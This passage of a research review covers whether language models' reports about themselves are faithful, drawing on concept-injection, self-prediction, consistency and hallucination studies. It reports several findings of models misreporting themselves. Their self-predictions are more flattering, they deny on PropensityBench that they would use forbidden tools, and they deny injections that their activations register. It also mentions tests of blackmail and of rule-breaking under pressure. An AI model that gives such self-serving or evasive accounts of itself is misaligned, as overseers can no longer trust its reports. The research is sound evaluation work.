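The mean was 0.34 for faithful adapters and 0.08 for unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The strict selection of pairs didn't create this difference, because 10 randomly chosen pairs gave a similar one (0.21). The most important layer for reports was layer 38 in both kinds of adapter. For choices, it was layer 38 in faithful adapters but layer 49 in unfaithful ones.

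Attribution scores only estimate what a component does, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the whole adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share. If the matrices that matter most for choosing a hotel can also restore the report about hotels, the two tasks must share some components. Randomly chosen matrices also recovered more in faithful adapters, which is consistent with broader sharing but means the ranking explains only part of the advantage.

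*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence from models trained to explain themselves. Swapping activations shifted a model's answers and explanations together, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model whose explanations did not track its own changed behaviour.

### What the similarity score can settle

The two groups of adapters overlap too much for the score to classify a single model reliably. The faithful adapters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a faithful adapter one standard deviation below the group's mean scores 0.08, which is the mean for unfaithful adapters. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as sufficient evidence of a faithful report, but warn that low similarity is not strong evidence against one. A faithful adapter with low similarity might also be producing accurate reports through a separate,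 ungrounded process.

Every faithful adapter sits on checkpoint 3000 and every unfaithful one on checkpoint 1000, so some of the difference between the groups could come from other effects of longer training. A comparison within one checkpoint avoids this problem. At checkpoint 1000, the model reported some of its 100 characters' preferences much better than others, and attribution similarity was slightly higher for the characters it reported better. But the correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375, which is much too weak for a user to judge which of the model's reports to believe.

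The preferences are unusually easy to describe. Five weights capture everything the model has to learn about Prometheus and hotels, whereas no list of five weights would explain how a model chooses a chess move. Training also added the preferences to finished models through small adapters. Abilities that form during pretraining may be spread through the network differently, and nobody has shown that moving them to earlier layers would make them easier to report.

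## Does the report describe the model that gives it?

Most questions people ask a model about itself have answers that are easier to guess than a randomly drawn taste in hotels. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether it would ever drop a correct answer because a user objected, and it correctly replies that it sometimes would. Many language models do this, and people have written a great deal about it, so the assistant could have given the same reply about any of its competitors. Its report would be correct but contain nothing specific to the model that gave it.

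Recent models seem to have little knowledge of which model they are. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic to identify themselves without the system prompt (the developer's opening instructions) that normally contains the answer. They identified the right family, such as ChatGPT or Claude, but not their tier or version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's small tier, predicted similar scores for themselves on the Epoch Capability Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. Even with web access and the ability to test themselves, the models barely revised such estimates. Variengien presents these as quick results and suggests that the models' picture of themselves may come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour.

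### Asking the same question about another subject

A tester can check for this by asking the same question about a different model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) does this with nine evaluations. One measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. A model answers multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. The rate varies by subject, so a model with accurate self-knowledge should be able to predict in which subjects it gives in most often.

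After measuring the rates, the tester asks the model to predict them and compares its answer with three other predictions. For the first, the same model predicts how often "capable AI agents in general" would give in. For the second, other models predict their own rates, and the tester checks how well those predictions fit the first model. The third, the consensus baseline, is the average rate at which the other models actually gave in, which the tester can calculate without asking the first model anything. A self-report doesn't have to beat this baseline, which uses real measurements, but it should contain information that the baseline and the generic answer lack.

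Blandfort and Pawar score each prediction by its correlation with the measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, because its predictions don't distinguish the subjects in which it gives in from those in which it doesn't. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, predicted 0% for every subject when it had only a description of the sycophancy test, and so scored zero. When it saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20, compared with 0.37 for the consensus baseline.

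### A description that fits other models almost as well

The other evaluations include tests for demographic bias in loan and job decisions, lying under pressure, and blackmail in fictional office scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar list twelve models, though three of the entries repeat a listed model at a different reasoning setting. The table gives the average correlation with the measured behaviour.

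| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A description of the situation** | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| **The exact test questions** | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The consensus baseline scored 0.53. Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The small gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, so the two questions probably work about equally well.

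The 0.35 is less damaging than it looks, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of the noise in any single model's answers. A fairer comparison checks one model's answers against each model's behaviour in turn. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the others, a self-advantage of only 0.02.

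Models also showed no advantage in predicting their own behavior from records of it. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model its measured rates in other conditions, its predictions for new conditions scored 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record as an outside analyst, scored 0.28. The frontier models did not do detectably better than the small ones. Their self-reports scored 0.02 higher on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so the study can't exclude a modest improvement.

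### How much there was to know

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much the models differ. If all models give in on the same subjects, a perfect self-report and a perfect generic report will be identical. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is its own:

share specific to the model = 1 − (correlation with the consensus baseline / noise ceiling)²

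The noise ceiling is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach given the random error in the measured rates. With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9, for example, the share would be 0.56. For accuracy on the academic subjects, the share was about 0.04, because largely the same subjects are hard for different models. We can therefore learn almost nothing about whether a model knows itself from a generic report on that evaluation.

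The share was as high as 0.97 on evaluations in which the model plays an airline's customer service agent and a simulated customer pushes it to break the rules. That left plenty of room for self-knowledge, but the models' predictions of their own rule-breaking scored only 0.11, even when they were shown the opening of each case. This isn't clear evidence that the models lack self-knowledge either, because they had to forecast a long conversation from its first moments and each score rests on just seven conditions.

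A partial correlation measures what a report adds to shared knowledge. Write r_sb for the correlation between self-report and behaviour, r_sc for self-report and consensus, and r_bc for behaviour and consensus:

partial correlation = (r_sb − r_sc × r_bc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_bc²))

Suppose a self-report correlates with behaviour at 0.40, and both correlate with the consensus at 0.60. After controlling for the consensus, the partial correlation is (0.40 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.06, so nearly all of the apparent self-knowledge was shared knowledge. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, self-reports based on a description had a partial correlation of 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. With the exact questions, it was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Even the 0.12 may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model could score above zero by understanding the questions better than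 the models that made up the baseline.

### The flattering answer

Asking models about themselves did make their predictions more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

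The bias was extreme on PropensityBench, an evaluation that measures whether models choose forbidden tools under pressure. When asked about any named model, the models constantly denied that it would. When they saw the exact cases, their predictions about themselves scored 0.06, compared with 0.43 for predictions about agents in general. So the models could tell which cases were risky, but something about being asked about themselves kept that knowledge out of their answers.

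This looks like withheld competence, but the withheld knowledge seems to be about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions, in which respondents report how many items on a list apply, but not which ones. It recovered nothing where direct questions had failed. They concede they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

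A model can have a pattern of behaviour even when its report of that behaviour is generic. If measurements show that it gives in more often on some subjects than on others, something in the model causes that difference. The report doesn't describe the pattern, and for most of these behaviours we can't say whether the model is unable to describe it or was never trained to. The generic question is better for someone who only wants a forecast, because the answers are about as accurate as those to the personal question and less biased.

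### Evidence for privileged access

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can get at that fact in a way that an outsider can't. The best-known evidence that models have such access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character of what it would write in response to a prompt. They also fine-tuned a second model to predict the first model's answers in the same way. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, although both had learned from records of the same behaviour.

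The consensus baseline would not have explained this result as easily, because the second model had learned about the first one in particular. But Singh and colleagues point out that the model may be simulating itself, partly working out the answer it would give and then reading the property from that answer. This counts as privileged access because an outsider with a different network can't do it, but it doesn't require the model to observe anything about its own internal states. The ability also appeared only after fine-tuning.

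Simulation might also explain why Blandfort and Pawar found so little. A model's answer to a single prompt forms in its activations as it reads the prompt, so fine-tuning can connect a report to it. But no single run of the network contains the rate at which a model gives in across twenty questions about law. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on each model's own measured rates, and the models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier behaviour, and the improvement didn't transfer broadly to other evaluations.

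*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) looked for privileged access in models without any special training. The study measured the probabilities that 21 open models assign to sentences, then asked the models about the same sentences. A model that gives "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here" has some grasp of subject-verb agreement, and it may also say that the first sentence is more grammatical when asked. Both methods showed good knowledge of grammar, but a model's answers did not follow its own probabilities more closely than they followed those of a very similar model.

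This result is useful for sorting self-reports because the models had the competence and often answered correctly. An investigator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the models knew their own grammar, when they may have been answering from knowledge of English grammar.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, turn this kind of comparison into a definition. They say a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with enough computing power could measure almost anything by running the model repeatedly. They tested models on their own temperature settings. A model might infer from the wild text it has just written that its temperature is high.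 That report would be correct and causally linked to the setting, but anyone else who read the text could draw the same conclusion. Models that appeared to introspect under a looser definition did not meet this one.

### Planting a state and asking about it

Behavioural comparisons always leave some doubt about what is inside the model. Lindsey avoids this by putting a known concept there, a method called concept injection. For the word "constellations", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer the prompt "Tell me about constellations", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The result is a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what is specific to constellations. In a new conversation, Lindsey added a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, and asked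 whether it detected one and what it was about.

The text is the same whether or not Lindsey injects anything, so the model can't find the answer there. It could still read the answer in its own output, if the injection made it start writing about stars. Lindsey therefore requires internality as well as accuracy and grounding, so the report must not depend on what the model has already written. A response counted as a success only if the model detected an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly, and remained coherent.

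Claude Opus 4.1 met all these conditions in roughly 20% of trials. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models reported a detection in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

The result depended heavily on how Lindsey asked. When the prompt was just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation of the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that Opus 4.1 had recognised the injected concept. Base models often claimed to detect a concept when none had been injected, and none of them detected injected concepts at a rate above its own false-alarm rate. Some kind of fine-tuning therefore seems necessary for the ability, or at least for showing it.

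An injection can change the report without the model recognising anything. It might make the model more likely to answer "yes", which would be a case of the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett warn about. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The injection might also push the model towards talking about constellations, and claiming a detection might be the easiest way to do that. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that let the model discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing, and the success rate was about the same (18% of 50 trials).

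These controls may not carry over to weaker models. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) describes injection tests on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where detection was partly a general shift towards answering "yes". The model kept some of the ability in harder versions of the task that offered ten sentences to choose from.

### Noticing an injection or noticing anything odd

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, and the results of the label-prediction test described earlier did not meet it. Neither did the results of an experiment in which researchers asked models to judge how strongly they held a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a text gave the answer as Rome. The models chose the right one of three levels in 42% to 54% of cases, while classifiers that saw only the place names scored 48% to 57%.

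Concept injection meets the first condition by design, so Singh and colleagues focus on the second, which they call second-order computation. It requires the model to have a representation that is about another of its representations. Every language model uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, but nobody calls that introspection. A fixed rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size could detect injections reliably without monitoring anything in this sense.

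In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, but nobody alters its activations directly. Because outsiders have no access to Claude's activations, the researchers tested two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B. Both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they also labelled the obsession trials as injections. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen3 mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

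This shows that a model can correctly answer "yes" without having identified an injection. The model may still have some access to its own states, because a system could notice a thought without knowing where it came from, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. People sometimes can't tell whether they remember an event or only heard about it, but we don't conclude that they have no access to their memories.

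Another of Lindsey's experiments also fits poorly with a general alarm for oddness. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. An alarm for unusual states should have reacted more strongly after the injection, but the model no longer reported the word as unusual. It seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations. This check works best at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts does. The two abilities therefore probably use different mechanisms, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

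Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the task more specific. They gave a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to answer with that word's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no earlier output of its own to read. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the words.

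| | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 54% | 89% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 44% | 63% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 66% | 88% |

Random vectors of the same size didn't produce this ability, and neither did writing the concept's name at the position without an injection. So the models weren't responding to just any disturbance or odd word. They may still have been responding to a particular kind of anomaly, one resembling a word out of place. Zou and colleagues accept that description and see no conflict, because in their view detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. Much of their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is therefore about what should count as introspective access.

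The success rates also overstate the models' ability. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the rates would be lower for arbitrary concepts. False alarms were sometimes very frequent. When the ten words were labeled with digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of the trials without an injection, so its detections in that setup are very weak evidence that it noticed an injection.

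Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller finds the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are still models that only their developers can examine. Shiller thinks researchers with special access now have to show that their models differ from the open ones.

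### When a denial means little

Missed injections are even harder to interpret than detections. Suppose a tester injects a concept in half of all trials, and the model detects 20% of the injections and never raises a false alarm. When the model denies an injection, the probability that there was one falls only from 50% to 44% (0.4 / 0.9). One denial is therefore very weak evidence that the state is absent. The same is true of a denial about a natural state if the model reports natural states no better than injected ones.

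A denial can contain signs of the state it denies. After Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, Opus 4.1 replied that it detected no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. With injections in late layers, it sometimes denied detecting a thought, used the injected word a moment later, and then corrected itself. The concept had clearly reached the parts of the network that produce words, although the model first denied detecting it.

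In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters during an earlier part of the conversation. The model denied the injections in its written answers. But the logit lens, a method that treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and reads off which tokens they favour, showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to nearly 40%, with only a small increase in false alarms.

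A tester using the original prompt would have recorded that the model almost never detected injections. The later result shows that the model had the information and could report it. It is unclear whether the ability was withheld or just hard to elicit. Shiller examines how models' denials of having mental states affect the results, but a model might also answer "no" because it didn't understand what the question referred to.

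Zou and colleagues found a mechanism that could produce this kind of silence. They studied attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In each model, one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which position to report, while 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports any position. The researchers set the gate heads' outputs to those produced by an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs to those produced by an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their state without an injection, the models answered "none" far more often, even though the router heads still carried the location.

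So a network can contain information about where a change was made while the model reports that nothing changed. Macar and colleagues (2026), whose study Zou and colleagues discuss, found a default in injection tests that resembles the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features produce the answer "no" unless others, which carry evidence of the injection, switch them off. If the same mechanism controls reports about natural states, a model may deny having those states for reasons unrelated to whether they are present. Nobody has yet shown that it does, because these experiments test only artificial injections and a narrow set of questions about them.

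## Consistency under repeated and reworded questions

Injection experiments require access to a model's activations, but anyone can ask a model the same question twice. If the model has the claimed pattern, its answers should change when, and only when, something relevant changes.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is a convenient test case. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, as Li, Zhang and colleagues recount in *The Model Says Walk* (2026).

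To test whether a model takes account of where the car has to be, the tester first asks the question many times, in separate conversations and at a temperature above 0, to see how much the answers vary by chance. Then the tester rewords the question and changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the car. The answer should remain "drive". Finally, the tester changes a detail that does matter. If the user is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, the answer should switch to "walk".

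The changed questions need checking too. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses pairs of edits to maths problems, one that rewords the problem but keeps its answer and one that changes a number and therefore the answer. A model that had memorised the original problem would tend to repeat the old answer after the second edit. The researchers used a strong model to confirm that the edited problems still had solutions.

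Changing a question can also make it depend on knowledge the original didn't require. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) discusses a model that judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the model also has to know what a dollar bill weighs, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that it can't compare weights.

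### Three kinds of agreement

A model's answers can agree with each other, with a rule the tester infers from them, or with a rule the model states. Only agreement with the stated rule is faithfulness, and that rule can still be wrong.

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave GPT-4 sets of coloured shapes with labels showing which ones fitted a hidden rule. The model had to state the rule and then label a new set. On 34 rules that needed only words like "and", "or" and "not", its labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time. But its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. One true rule excluded circles unless they were blue. The model's version, "rectangle or triangle", fitted 93% of the labels it had seen. The two rules differ only on blue circles, so a tester couldn't have told which one the model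 was using from its answers about other shapes.

The 96.3% is less impressive than it looks because the model wrote the rule before the labels and could have just followed it. The model labelled 98.7% of the later objects correctly when it didn't have to state a rule, and 93.4% when it did. Something better than the stated rule may have guided its labels when it didn't have to state one, although the different prompt might also explain the drop. A tester who wants to compare behaviour with a stated rule should collect the two in separate conversations, as the researchers did in the hotel experiment.

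### Measuring the spread of answers

Counting different answers is harder than it sounds, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample ten answers and put two in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a version that needs only counts:

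semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The questions in this table come from Farquhar and colleagues, but the counts are illustrative.

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which country has fado as its national music?** | Portugal 9, Spain 1 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| **What does the stard10 protein do?** | Regulates growth signals 4, moves lipids 3, shapes the cell's skeleton 2, controls recombination 1 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 1.28 |

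Ten answers with the same meaning would have a semantic entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings would have a semantic entropy of 2.30. In tests on 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Entropy based on exact wording had an AUROC of 0.69.

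The grouping sometimes separates answers that are compatible. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups. An even split between the two would score 0.69, even though the answers don't conflict.

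A more basic limit is that the score doesn't depend on which group of answers is correct. If nine of the ten fado answers had been Spain and one Portugal, the entropy would still be 0.33.

### What twenty failures can establish

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times, with the distance set at 100 metres. It never recommended driving. If the model's true rate of recommending it is p, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

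p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So a model that recommended driving in 14% of conversations would still have a one-in-twenty chance of failing every time. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take 299 consecutive failures.

Even then, the limit would apply only to that wording. When Jo told the same model to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it recommended driving 85% of the time. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given this instruction alone. When the instruction was placed inside longer prompts, the model answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials with one prompt and 0 of 20 with another.

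In that condition, 6 replies correctly recommended driving, but only 2 of them mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Another 5 replies mentioned this but didn't recommend driving.

### Stable falsehoods

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. They took a model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

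Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. This drop is partly true by definition, because the researchers selected errors where the model's answers did not vary. More worryingly, every other method they tried also did worse on these errors, including classifiers that read the model's activations.

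Asking a different model often helps. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But models can share falsehoods as well. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected nearly 200,000 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named didn't exist, and all five models invented the same 104 names. (An earlier count was 127, but it included 26 names that were correct in the code where they appeared.)

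When a model keeps giving the same answer, something stable in the model presumably produces it, but that may be a common misconception or a habit of making up plausible names rather than knowledge. Self-reports can be consistent for equally poor reasons. In the sycophancy test, for example, Llama-3.3-70B made identical predictions for every subject.

### Separating a shortcut from the claimed pattern

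To rule out a shortcut, the tester needs a question on which the shortcut and the claimed pattern lead to different answers. For the car wash question, one shortcut is to recommend walking whenever the distance is short. Another is to recommend driving whenever someone asks this kind of question, because it seems the safer answer.

| Question | Considers where the car must be | Walks short distances | Drives by default |
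|---|---|---|---|
| **Wash the car, 50 metres away** | Drive | Walk | Drive |
| **The same, reworded** | Drive | Walk | Drive |
| **Wash the car, 5 kilometres away** | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| **Buy a gift card at the car wash, 50 metres away** | Walk | Walk | Drive |

Rewording the question does not change the answer in any column, so the tester could not learn from a hundred paraphrases why a model recommends driving. The longer distance is even less useful, because all three columns then have the same answer. The tester needs both the first and last questions, because a model that uses only distance fails the first and a model with a driving default fails the last.

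Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs and had people check them. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint that the item is too heavy to carry. Selectivity is the rate at which a model chooses the more cautious action when the constraint applies, minus the rate at which it does so when the constraint is removed. A model that always makes the same choice scores 0. The table shows four of the ten models they tested.

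| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| **Human raters** | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on the usual kind of test, in which the constraint always applies, but ranked fourth of the ten on selectivity. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

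Prompts that seem to fix the problem need the same check. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions where the constraint applied but didn't improve the model's selectivity on the pairs. Jo's result may therefore show better reasoning about the car, a stronger tendency to recommend driving, or both.

In seven open models, Li and colleagues could also measure how strongly each favoured walking over driving to a car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In all seven, the preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but was shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. If the need to bring the car had determined their answers, the models would have favoured driving at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right, but mainly because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

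The shift appeared in all of these models, so something in them does track the constraint. Because it is one influence among several, it is true in a weak sense that the model takes account of where the car has to be, but saying that the model knows this is too strong.

### Patterns that only some wordings reach

Inconsistent answers are also ambiguous, because irrelevant features of a question can change the answers of a model that has the relevant knowledge. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger size, fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt all reduce this sensitivity.

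In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The most damaging word-level change, such as adding typos or odd spacing, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the worst paraphrase lowered them by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions, so a test that uses only neat paraphrases can make a model look steadier than it would be with real users.

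Changing the surrounding text can turn reliable right answers into confident wrong ones. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then added an opening message written as if by a child who wanted help with a school project, and the model got some of the questions wrong. Across settings, the models they tested made between 10% and 40% of such errors with high certainty.

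Many of the same questions produced confident errors again when the prompt had a different opening, about two students, so these errors weren't just noise. For Llama on one set of questions, the overlap was 27%, compared with under 4% for random selections of errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found that models that know the same fact often fail on it under different conditions. A confident error in one setting is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

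In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that two small open models had got wrong and retried them with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. At least one variant produced the right answer for 62% of the questions, while 36% got a confident wrong answer every time. About ten paraphrases were enough for the classification of questions to stabilize.

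The 62% probably includes some lucky guesses. For a typical recovered question, the model answered only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases correctly. If a model with no knowledge had a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time, it would have a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't contain hints, but that doesn't rule out guessing. A tester should compare the success rate with the rate for questions about invented people or events, where the model can only guess.

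The 36% does not measure absent competence either. When the researchers told the model it could answer "I don't know", the share of questions with only confident wrong answers fell to 4%. For another 32%, the model expressed uncertainty at least once and never answered correctly. Kim and colleagues treat the questions that no variant recovers as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, since another wording might produce the correct answer. The model may recall some facts only in a context like the one in which it learned them.

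## Recognition and hints after a failed answer

A model that recalls a fact only in the right context has stored it, but most questions fail to retrieve it. Memory researchers, following Endel Tulving, call knowledge available if a person has stored it and accessible if they can produce it when asked. A wrong answer shows only that the knowledge wasn't accessible. To find out whether it was available, a tester can let the model choose from several options or give it a small hint.

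People can know a word without being able to say it, as when it is on the tip of their tongue. They can often explain what it means and sometimes give its first letter. *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, a review of this research, describes speakers in this state as having reached the word's meaning but not its sound. Hearing the first sound or syllable often lets them finish the word. That is too little to teach anyone a word, so a person who can complete it presumably knew it already.

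A correct answer after a hint is weaker evidence of prior knowledge when the hint gives away more of the answer. In *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon in older adults with subjective memory complaints*, Korean speakers answered correctly 69% to 78% of the time after syllable hints. But the hints supplied the first and last syllables, and Korean names usually have three, so usually only the middle syllable was missing.

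### Twenty-one attempts and one letter

In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), Xia, Zhang and colleagues adapted the human test for language models. In their clearest case, they asked Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, for the word that means the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting or working with others. The right answer was "unilateralism", but the model answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21.

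The researchers then showed the model four words, in four different orders, and it chose "unilateralism" every time. When they told it that the word begins with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 attempts. It never produced the word in 20 new attempts without the hint, or when the hint gave a wrong letter.

The new attempts without a hint are necessary because, as with the car wash question, repeated failures don't prove that the model can never give the right answer. The wrong letter tests whether any hint, even a false one, would move the model from "isolationism" to the right word.

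Xia and colleagues ran this procedure on 1,503 English and 903 Chinese dictionary definitions, with six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They removed proper names and definitions that gave away part of the answer. A language model reworded the remaining definitions so that they wouldn't match a dictionary word for word, and listed the synonyms that should count as correct. The models failed all 21 attempts on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones. The table shows how often they then produced a word they had failed on.

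| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **New attempts, no hint** | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| **Correct first letter or character** | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| **Wrong first letter or character** | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The correct hint therefore added 50.3 percentage points in English and 29.8 in Chinese (Xia and colleagues calculate both from unrounded rates), and it helped every model in both languages. Without the first row, a tester would have credited the hint with the one English word in nine that the models produced on a simple retry. Subtracting the third row from the second would also exaggerate the benefit, because a wrong letter makes the model less likely to produce the right word.

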